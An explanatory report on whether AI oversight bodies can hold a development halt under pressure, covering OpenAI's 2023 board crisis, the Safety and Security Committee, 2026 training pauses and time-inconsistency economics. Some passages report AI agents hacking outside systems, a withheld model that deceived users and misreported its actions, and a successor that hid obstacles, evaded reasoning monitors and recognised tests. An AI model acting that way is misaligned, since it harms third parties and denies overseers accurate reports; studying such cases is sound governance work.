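# Can an AI safety oversight body credibly commit to halting development under pressure to reverse?

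## What would it mean for a safety body to commit to a halt?

An AI safety oversight body is a committee, trust, board or agency with a formal say over whether the development or release of an AI system may continue. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the GPT and Claude models respectively, have built such bodies into their corporate structures, and some governments have given similar powers to agencies. A halt is a binding stop on the training, internal use or release of a system. Halting costs money and delays work, which soon gives investors, staff, customers and politicians worried about rival countries reasons to want the halt undone. Reversal pressure is their efforts to end a halt before the company has met the conditions for lifting it.

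### Who can order a halt

Four kinds of body might count as a safety body. A board committee is a group of directors who hold a specific power for the whole board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), for example, can require safeguards or stop a release. In a trust, trustees hold rights over a company for a stated purpose. The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its directors. An outside evaluator, such as the testing group METR, is an independent organisation that examines a company's models or safety practices and reports on them. A government agency takes its powers from legislation. The European Commission, for instance, can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model.

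Some of these bodies cannot halt development. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators can inspect and warn, but the company decides. Legislation does little to change this. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. The undertakings to delay or withhold development were voluntary and came from three developers' own frameworks and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024.

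### Training, internal use and release

Developers first pretrain a large model on an enormous body of text, using clusters of specialised chips. In post-training, they shape its behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. A halt on training stops one or more of these stages. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, after agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

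The main loss from a training halt is time, since no customer loses a product. That delay can set a company back against its rivals while hardly slowing the technology as a whole. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In a passage quoted on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues while pretraining waits.

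Internal use, or internal deployment, means making a working system available only to people inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that such systems often run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than anything sold to the public, and that companies use them to write code and speed up their own research. A halt on internal use therefore slows work on the next model. Lifland estimated that a 14-day wait before each new model could assist with AI research would, if the company kept to it throughout, delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. This wait recurs with every model, whereas the pretraining delay happened once, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable. But they suggest that a rule on internal use can have a larger effect than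 a much longer pause in pretraining, and that researchers and managers will feel it every day.

A halt on release costs revenue, and customers notice at once if the model is already on sale. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality and, as Perez recounts, withdrew both models from everyone three days after Fable 5's public release. Holding back an unreleased model is less disruptive. OpenAI did so with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It gave up expected sales, but no customer had to rebuild a product that relied on the model.

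Outsiders can confirm a withdrawal from sale themselves, but they learn about a training halt largely from the company, and often late. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had revealed a pause of several weeks only after the fact, as OpenAI had done the month before. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic's later delay was a pause at all, or whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have moved to post-training anyway. Internal use is even harder to observe. Public products generate user reports, press coverage and independent research, but Kwon and Casper found no equivalent for systems used only inside the company. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires summaries of risks from internal use but provides no independent check on them.

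A body that wants its halt to last faces a tradeoff between easy verification and customer pressure. A withdrawal from sale is easy to verify, but it gives thousands of paying customers a reason to complain. A halt on internal use avoids those complaints, but a company could lift it quietly.

The choice of form also depends on which systems already exist. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) separates the capacity to restrict training, post-training and inference (running a finished model), and observes that limits on training matter less once someone has trained a dangerous system. Authorities would then have to police how people run it, which is why *The Closing Window* (2026) judges it far easier never to train such a model. A halt on release can also come late, since companies will use their most advanced systems in-house first, as *AI Behind Closed Doors*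 (2025) stresses. The same work found that in most cases the word "deploy" could cover more than public release, so it is unclear whether a promise not to deploy a model would stop the company's own engineers from using it.

### Power, intention and belief

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe someone will keep even when it becomes hard to do so. Suppose a man drives to a party at seven o'clock, gives a friend his car keys, and asks her to hold on to them whatever he says at midnight. At midnight he feels sober and taxis are expensive, so he asks for the keys back. He no longer wants to follow the plan that was best at seven, which economists call time inconsistency.

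The friend has the power to stop the drinker from driving because she holds his car keys. But she may not intend to use that power, or she may firmly intend to at seven and waver by midnight. What he does in between depends mostly on whether he believes she will refuse to return the keys. If he expects her to refuse, he books a taxi in advance. If he expects to change her mind, he makes no other plan, and by midnight she is under much more pressure than necessary. An AI company is in his position when it schedules a launch. Managers who expect the oversight body to hold firm have reason to finish the safeguards early, while managers who expect it to give in will sign contracts with customers first.

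FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had broad powers over Credit Suisse, used many of them and voiced concern for years. But it never used its strongest power, Rosenbacke and colleagues write, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. They conclude that an AI stop authority that nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". That goes a little far, since a power that everyone fears may never need using. But they are right that a company takes a warning seriously only if it expects an order to follow, a point that comes from the theory of responsive regulation.

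It is just as easy to find an intention to halt with no separate power to enforce it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes a general pause and believes that safe development is possible, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". There is no reason to doubt that this is sincere, but it leaves the company to judge whether its own beliefs have changed at the moment when it has the most to lose by changing them.

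Written promises to halt vary in how much discretion they leave developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on whether they had a policy of pausing development when safeguards fell short. The best four scored 50 per cent, and the other eight 25 per cent or less. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at critical levels of capability but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. Meta's promise covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a threat, so it could cease to apply if a rival had an equally dangerous model. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models, and until February 2026 its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's published policy on catastrophic risk, included a commitment to pause.

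### Four routes of reversal

People who want a halt undone can go about it in four ways.

- Overriding the decision: a party with the formal power to do so sets the halt aside, as when a full board votes to release a model that its safety committee has blocked.
- Replacing the people: someone removes the officials who ordered the halt, or waits for their terms to end, and appoints others who will lift it.
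- Rewriting the rules: a company redefines the danger threshold just as its new model reaches it.
- Going around the body: a company withholds the information or staff that the body needs, or moves the activity outside its jurisdiction, as when engineers go on using a model in-house that the body has barred only from release.

When someone overrides a halt, it is at least clear who made the decision. Replacing a supervisor can look like ordinary turnover, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues judge a supervisor's independence by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. Rewriting the rules is harder to interpret, because companies also have good reasons to revise old rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was redrafting its Preparedness Framework, the company's main document on dangerous capabilities, as its models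 approached or reached the framework's critical thresholds. OpenAI was adding safeguards at the time. Redrafting the framework would be a reversal if the new version allowed a model that the old version had stopped.

A company can bypass a safety body without acting in bad faith. Engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A committee that relied on the company for its facts could hardly have acted sooner, regardless of its charter.

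### Why central banks are the usual comparison

Central banks face a similar tradeoff. Higher interest rates hurt borrowers and can put people out of work now, while the benefit of stable prices comes later, so politicians facing an election are tempted to forgo it. Kohn (2026), a former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, said that electoral incentives make a credible commitment to price stability hard to sustain when politicians control monetary policy. Governments have therefore delegated the decision to central banks. Kohn recalled that Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon pressed their Fed chairs, William McChesney Martin and Arthur Burns, for lower rates, and observed that inflation often follows when central banks yield to such sustained pressure.

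Central banks also have a long record of attempts to block particular routes of reversal. Members of the Federal Reserve's board serve long, staggered terms, and a president can remove them only "for cause", generally understood to mean serious misconduct. The Federal Reserve also controls its own budget. But Kohn warns that legal protections are not enough on their own, and that independence also depends on norms, including the principle that policy disagreements are not grounds for dismissal. Kohn says President Trump has in effect been challenging that norm.

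The comparison with central banks has limits. Kohn notes that the Federal Reserve's independence applies mainly to monetary policy and does not extend to its regulatory work, which is "more inherently political". A body that stops one company's model is closer to a regulator than to a committee setting a rate for the whole economy, so it may be asking for independence that even central banks lack when they regulate. Its successes are also harder to point to than the inflation rate, which anyone can look up, because they are accidents that didn't happen.

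### Declared and kept

To commit to a halt, a safety body has to keep it in place until the company has met its conditions, and someone has to be able to check those conditions. Announcing a halt is easier, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had done so by late 2026. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model behaves as its makers intend, but it didn't say how much evidence would be enough or name an outsider to judge it. Anthropic delayed pretraining to improve security and alignment and set a minimum of six weeks, which could pass whether or not security had improved.

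The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended more clearly. A method of bypassing safeguards had prompted the government's order. Anthropic trained a classifier, a filter that screens requests, to block that method, and access returned in stages until Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Perez calls this the kind of structured reopening that current rules almost entirely neglect. None of the forty instruments in the survey fully specifies when operation may resume. But the government never published its order, so outsiders cannot compare the terms of the reopening with any terms set at the start.

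An oversight body can also have good reasons to end a halt early. Paul Volcker, who led the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation from 1979, dropped strict control of the money supply in 1982, when the link between money growth and inflation had weakened. Kohn counts this as good judgement because Volcker kept the goal of stable prices. An oversight body may similarly learn that a danger was smaller than it feared, or that a different safeguard deals with it. Ending the halt for such reasons differs from giving way because the decision rests on new evidence about the system rather than on the growing burden of waiting. Outsiders can tell the difference only if the body wrote down its conditions for ending the halt before the pressure began.

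## What has happened when AI safety bodies met resistance?

There is no public case in which a company's safety body ordered a halt, faced a determined campaign to lift it, and then held out or gave in, so the evidence is indirect. Staff, investors and customers have made AI companies reverse decisions other than safety halts. Companies have also kept some safety halts in place, apparently against little opposition.

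### OpenAI's board, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a profit-making subsidiary, and the board had clear legal power to act because a majority of the nonprofit's directors could remove the chief executive or one another. Investors had no vote, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. Four of the six directors voted for the dismissal: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who lost the chairmanship and resigned the same day. In its statement, the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with directors but gave no examples.

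By Saturday, investors and executives were pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday the talks broke down, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow them there unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. About 500 of the roughly 770 employees had signed by the morning, and the total soon passed 700. The signers included Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

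Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer's seat, and Altman rejoined the board the following March.

Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured the staff that there were jobs for all of them, and its chief technology officer publicly promised to match their pay. Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without Altman. This motive is hard to separate from loyalty to Altman or irritation with a board that would not explain itself.

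Nobody had the power to override the board, but the directors reversed their own decision because they would control a company with almost no one in it if the staff left. The settlement included replacing the people, one of the four routes of reversal. The whole process took less than five days.

Musk v. Altman, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins, went to trial in 2026. In a deposition before the trial, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman. He had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, relying heavily on material from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He also recalled that when executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this could be consistent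 with its mission. At least one director had therefore considered that outcome and was prepared to accept it, but the board as a whole was not once the staff letter had made it likely.

Taylor, who now chairs both the nonprofit's and the company's boards, was asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. He replied that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers from two advocacy groups, criticised OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and objects that Taylor's answer leaves out the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company. Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may mean less than the campaign fears. Still, he joined the board as part of the settlement that ended the 2023 crisis, and the directors he replaced had understood the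 nonprofit's role very differently.

The board had dismissed an executive but had not ordered a halt, and its decision did not stop any training, internal use or release. Shear said publicly that the directors had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the events for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. A halt on one model might well have provoked less anger, since it would have left a popular chief executive in his job. But the people who reversed the dismissal could resist a halt in the same way, by threatening to work somewhere else.

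### Advisory boards at Google and Axon

In March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who were to meet four times that year. The council was to advise the company on AI ethics and had no power to stop any of its work. Employees objected to one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation think tank, because of her statements on transgender people and immigration. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition for her removal. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

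The employees petitioned Google to remove one member of the council, which had not given any advice. The case therefore has little bearing on whether a company will respect an unwelcome decision. But Google responded by disbanding the whole council, which shows how easily a company can abolish a body that exists only because the company announced it.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board that lasted longer. In 2019 the company took the board's advice not to put facial recognition on body cameras. The board later spent about a year considering a small trial of Taser-armed drones for police, and in May 2022 it voted eight to four against it. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, announced that the company would develop Taser drones for use in schools,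 a much bigger plan than the trial the board had just rejected.

Within days nine of the board's twelve members resigned. Their resignations and public criticism led Smith to pause the project, which their vote had not done. But they could resign only once, and afterwards they had no say in how long the pause lasted. Axon set up a new advisory council and expanded its drone business. In 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, whose small drones police and soldiers fly inside buildings, and in 2024 it bought Dedrone, which makes systems for detecting and stopping other people's drones. Neither purchase revived the Taser drone, but the terms of the pause would not have prevented Axon from reviving it, because the company had set no conditions for ending the pause.

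At Axon, the pressure to reverse came from the top of the company after a national tragedy. Smith seems to have believed that the drones would save children's lives. A safety body should expect some opponents to argue this way, since people who want a halt lifted will often have a humane reason as well as a commercial one. A medical researcher waiting for a better model could make a similar case.

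### Customers and the return of GPT-4o

Customers got OpenAI to reverse a decision even faster than its staff had. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm manner, and some described losing it as losing a friend. Users complained online in large numbers and threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Within about a day Altman promised to bring the model back for paying customers, and it returned within a week.

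OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o to simplify its product, not for safety reasons, so it had little reason to resist once customers objected. The case shows only how much pressure customers can apply, and how quickly, when a company takes away something they use every day.

In January 2026 OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. Some of them protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. Most of the model's users had moved to newer ones by then, so much less revenue was at stake. A safety halt can rarely wait for customers to switch, because a model is likely to be at its most popular when someone discovers that it is dangerous. But a company that can point to a real danger has a better answer to complaints than OpenAI had in August 2025.

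### The Safety and Security Committee's two delays

The SSC's record looks much better. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. In November 2025 he told O'Brien that it could request delays until OpenAI had met certain conditions (*The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, 2025). He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential.

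Six months later, in May 2026, Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" of models. On many other occasions the committee had asked for information or data before its final review, and the wait for an answer had delayed the release. He also testified that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

This is the best available evidence that a safety body inside an AI company can stop a release and have the company comply. However, Not For Private Gain notes that the public does not know when the two delays took place or what prompted them. Kolter's account also did not establish how much they hurt the company. A three-day delay for a missing test result would be routine, while a three-month delay with a rival's model already on sale would be a serious test of the company's willingness to comply. Kolter also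 had some interest in describing the committee as effective, though inventing the delays in court would have been a considerable risk.

The absence of pushback may mean that OpenAI's managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays they were already willing to accept. Kolter spoke of requesting delays, and if the company agrees to every request, the committee never has to find out what would happen if it issued an order. The smaller delays in his testimony may be more encouraging, because they suggest that the committee does not simply approve what it receives and that managers cannot count on a release date until it has finished its review.

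### OpenAI's own halts in 2026

OpenAI has also halted work in its own name, beginning with the training pause that followed the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The pressure to resume is easier to see here. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its measures on 18 August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public, and neither would have wanted investors to think it was falling behind.

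OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, the company first set new safety and security requirements for the training environment, and it kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. A halt is supposed to end with such safeguards in place, but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI was devising them when it already needed them, because its Preparedness Framework contained none for models at the critical level. Outsiders could not tell whether the halt ended because the work was done or because the company would not wait more than ten more days.

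OpenAI's decision a month later to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent example of a halt on release. The company had planned to launch the model in October, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that it had dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) adds that the model failed to tell people about actions it had or had not taken.

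It is unclear who made the decision. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributed it to the company, which was responding to its researchers' concerns, and Jain, an executive, explained it publicly. The SSC may have ordered the halt, approved it or only heard about it. The case is therefore only weak evidence about the committee, but it is evidence that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a finished model and that its researchers can get it to do so.

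OpenAI's losses from not releasing GPT-6.1 were probably modest. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, so customers already had a model only a few weeks old. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1's planned release, depending on the October date OpenAI had in mind. The company lost some sales and prestige, and it had to hold its annual developer conference on 29 September without its newest model.

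OpenAI also faced little visible pressure to reverse its decision, and some of the pressure it did face favoured caution. In the weeks before the announcement, the company had admitted that its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and several American government websites, and had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected comments from academics, who mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone was debating it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Launching a model that its own researchers considered deceptive could easily have harmed OpenAI more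 than the delay did.

### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

Whether the halt on GPT-6.1 held depends on what OpenAI fixed before it released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside testers had some influence. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, received access to Astra on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later. It had asked an early variant, with the external filters switched off, for help evading the screening that is meant to catch dangerous biological orders, and the model rarely refused. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. OpenAI made this change in response to the findings, less than three weeks before launch, but it fixed a different fault from the ones that had stopped GPT-6.1.

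The evidence on those earlier faults is less reassuring. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its report on the model's tests and safeguards, on the day of the release. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz went through its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet and tightened its internal security.

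GPT-6.1 was held back partly because it gave misleading reports about its own work. The model OpenAI released in November was somewhat worse in this respect than GPT-6, which it had been selling since September. The November model may still have been much better than GPT-6.1, but the main findings compare it only with GPT-6. In September, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford had warned in comments to the Science Media Centre that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause. This worry is more serious when a model recognises tests more often.

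OpenAI may have set a standard, held back a model that failed it, and released one that passed. Or it may have held back a model that was embarrassingly bad and released the next one because it was good enough to sell. Jain had said that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar", but outsiders could have told which happened only if OpenAI had published the bar and both models' results against it. She had also described a tradeoff between keeping a model within the scope of its task and avoiding "laziness" when it runs into difficulty. That suggests OpenAI was judging a balance more than applying a fixed threshold, and such a judgement can shift without anyone noticing.

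### The dismissals of October 2026

A safety body depends on staff to report problems, so the company's treatment of those staff affects whether the body can act. Within days of the GPT-6.1 decision, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that an internal investigation had found that they mishandled sensitive information, and that some of it might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

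OpenAI gave its account a week later. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had dismissed them for a breach of trust. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe what any of the three had done.

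The three had meanwhile written to the SSC and two other internal bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press, and each gives an explanation. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face incident, and says he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing. He said separately that OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it after she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

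Neither side has published enough for an outsider to decide between them. A company is entitled to dismiss people who pass on its secrets, and OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot release without disclosing more secrets. The researchers' explanations are more specific than the company's, but the researchers are defending their own conduct. Balesni went further than the letter, writing that he believed all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

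None of the three says that OpenAI punished them for taking a concern to the SSC. By the accounts given so far, the dispute was mostly about contact with people outside the company. Balesni says he had discussed his work with board members and senior executives, so he at least had access to the company's leadership. Researchers' objections had also just helped to stop GPT-6.1. The dismissals therefore don't show that OpenAI's staff can no longer raise concerns internally.

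The effect on the people who remain is more worrying. Korbak and colleagues argue that if behaviour that was normal in September is grounds for sudden dismissal in October, everyone has to guess what is allowed. An engineer who is unsure of the rules will probably say less, even to people entitled to hear it. This could weaken the SSC without anyone intending it, whether or not the dismissals were justified. It would also be very hard to detect, because the only sign would be that the committee received fewer warnings. The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would reduce the guesswork with little downside.

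### Employees who wanted to slow down

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, is evidence that a company's staff will not always side with growth, although the 2023 letter might suggest otherwise. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues put the number of signatories from OpenAI at 394.

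The 2023 letter was stronger than the 2026 letter. In 2023 more than nine in ten of OpenAI's employees signed, and they threatened to leave within days for jobs that Microsoft had already offered them. In 2026 the signatories were a minority of a company that had grown to several thousand people, and they made no threat. They addressed a government rather than their managers and asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, so someone could sign that letter and still object to a halt that applied only to OpenAI.

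But the 2026 signatories had less to gain personally than the employees of 2023, who were defending a share sale that would make many of them rich. The later signatories were asking for something that could reduce the value of their shares shortly before the company went public, which is some reason to believe they were sincere. OpenAI's staff are evidently more divided than they were in 2023, and a safety body that ordered a halt now could expect some of them to support it. The directors had almost no staff support in 2023, partly because they had given employees no reason to support them.

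### A small and lopsided record

Reversals in these cases were quick. OpenAI's board held out for less than five days, Google's council lasted nine days, and OpenAI gave in over GPT-4o in about one. But in none of these cases was anyone trying to lift a safety halt. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment from the RSP in February 2026 is not an example either, because it changed a rule rather than lifting a halt. The halts that held faced little opposition that outsiders can identify, with the partial exception of OpenAI's training pause. Comparing the two groups therefore cannot show whether those halts held because they were made for safety or because they faced less pressure.

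There are also far too few cases to estimate how often halts hold. If the SSC's two delays were a fair sample of all the halts it might ever order, both would hold about one time in twenty even if 78 per cent of such halts failed. Two successes therefore rule out very little, and they were probably not a fair sample, since a committee is likely to start with the easier cases.

The public record is also skewed toward contested halts, because uncontested ones produce no leaks, resignations or open letters. The public learned of the SSC's two delays only because Kolter testified in a lawsuit, and it learned of the GPT-6.1 decision from a newspaper. Other safety bodies may have stopped releases without outsiders finding out. If so, halts are less fragile than the public record suggests.

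Quiet failures are missing from the public record too. A chair might drop a request after a difficult phone call, or a committee might never ask for a halt because it expects to lose. Some decisions never reach a committee. Not For Private Gain cites OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident, in which staff connected suspicious activity to a test on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". That decision became public only because the agents went on to attack another company.

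## Why would a body that meant to halt give way?

A committee may drop a halt under pressure because its members lost their nerve or never meant what they said. But sincere, well-informed members can also give way, because a halt that was worth promising may not be worth carrying out when the time comes. In a paper on government policy, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who shared the 2004 Nobel prize in economics, showed how this happens.

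### Houses on a flood plain

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, describe a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. If people do build there, the government's best course is to protect the houses with expensive dams and levees. If the government announces that it will never do so, developers don't believe it, because they know a sensible government will protect families who already live there. They build the houses, and the government then builds the levees. If the developers had believed the announcement, nobody would have moved in, and the government would never have had to leave anyone unprotected.

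The government's aims stay the same, and it learns nothing new. But before any houses are built, refusing to build levees discourages people from building there, as well as leaving any houses they do build exposed. Once the houses exist, refusing only leaves them exposed. Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if it is the best choice in every period, given what people have already decided and that officials will choose later policies in the same way. Confusingly, the consistent policy here is to give in and build the levees. The best plan overall is inconsistent, because the official who has to carry it out would by then prefer to do something else.

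The policy that is best to plan in advance and the one that looks best when the time comes are the same if the later policy has no influence on people's earlier decisions, or if those decisions make no difference to society. Otherwise, giving in leaves society worse off. This happens even if officials take full account of the future, as Kydland and Prescott assume, because nothing makes a later official consider how people's expectations of that official's decision affected what they did earlier.

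The problem doesn't require a conflict of aims either. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, says the surprising part is that it arises even in a society of identical households. A man who gives up his car keys before drinking and wants them back at midnight is a different case, because drink has changed what he wants. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) traces that kind of inconsistency to an older literature on changing preferences. Kydland and Prescott's official wants to abandon the earlier plan even though his preferences have stayed the same.

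Governments do sometimes keep commitments that they could later gain from breaking. Once someone has invented a drug, the best policy for that drug is to let everyone copy it. Yet hardly anyone proposes abolishing patents on existing inventions, because people can see that this would discourage future inventors. Kydland and Prescott complained that economists recognized this problem with patents but missed it with inflation.

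### The inflation model

Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, developed the inflation case into a full model. They used unemployment, but the same model is a little simpler with output. It has six symbols:

- π is inflation, which the central bank chooses.
- πe is the inflation that workers and firms expected when they agreed on wages.
- y is the output gap, the amount by which output exceeds its normal level.
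- a measures how strongly output responds to surprise inflation.
- k is how far above normal society would like output to be.
- λ is the weight that society gives to output compared with inflation.

Two equations connect them, with L standing for society's loss:

y = a(π − πe)

L = π² + λ(y − k)²

The first equation holds because wages are fixed for a while. If prices rise faster than people expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more. Expected inflation has no such effect because wages already allow for it. The second equation counts both inflation and output below what society wants as losses. Society wants output above normal because, in Barro and Gordon's account, taxes and unemployment benefits lead people to work and produce less than would be best. A central banker who wants more output therefore shares the public's aims.

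The bank acts after workers and firms have agreed on wages, so it treats πe as fixed. A little more inflation adds 2π to the loss for each unit, and the extra output takes away 2λa(k − y). The bank stops where the two are equal, at π = λa(k − y). But workers and firms can work this out as well as the bank can, and they build that inflation into wages. There is then no surprise, y is zero, and inflation is

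π = λak

If λ = 0.5, a = 1 and k = 4, inflation is 2, output is no higher than normal, and the loss is 2² + 0.5 × 4² = 12. If the bank could bind itself to zero inflation, output would be the same and the loss would be 8, so the bank's freedom to choose inflation adds 4 to the loss.

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People trust the promise and the bank breaks it | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 5.33 |
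| People trust the promise and the bank keeps it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| People expect inflation and get it | 2 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| People expect inflation and the bank refuses | 2 | 0 | −2 | 18 |

A central bank that promises low inflation can do better by breaking its promise once people trust it, so people don't trust it. The worst result comes when the bank means to keep its promise and nobody believes it. Workers have already won large pay rises, and when prices don't rise to match, firms lay people off. The bank can then reduce the loss from 18 to 12 by giving in and letting prices rise. A safety body that sincerely intends to halt development is in the same position if it discovers late that nobody took it seriously, so sincerity is not enough to keep it from giving way.

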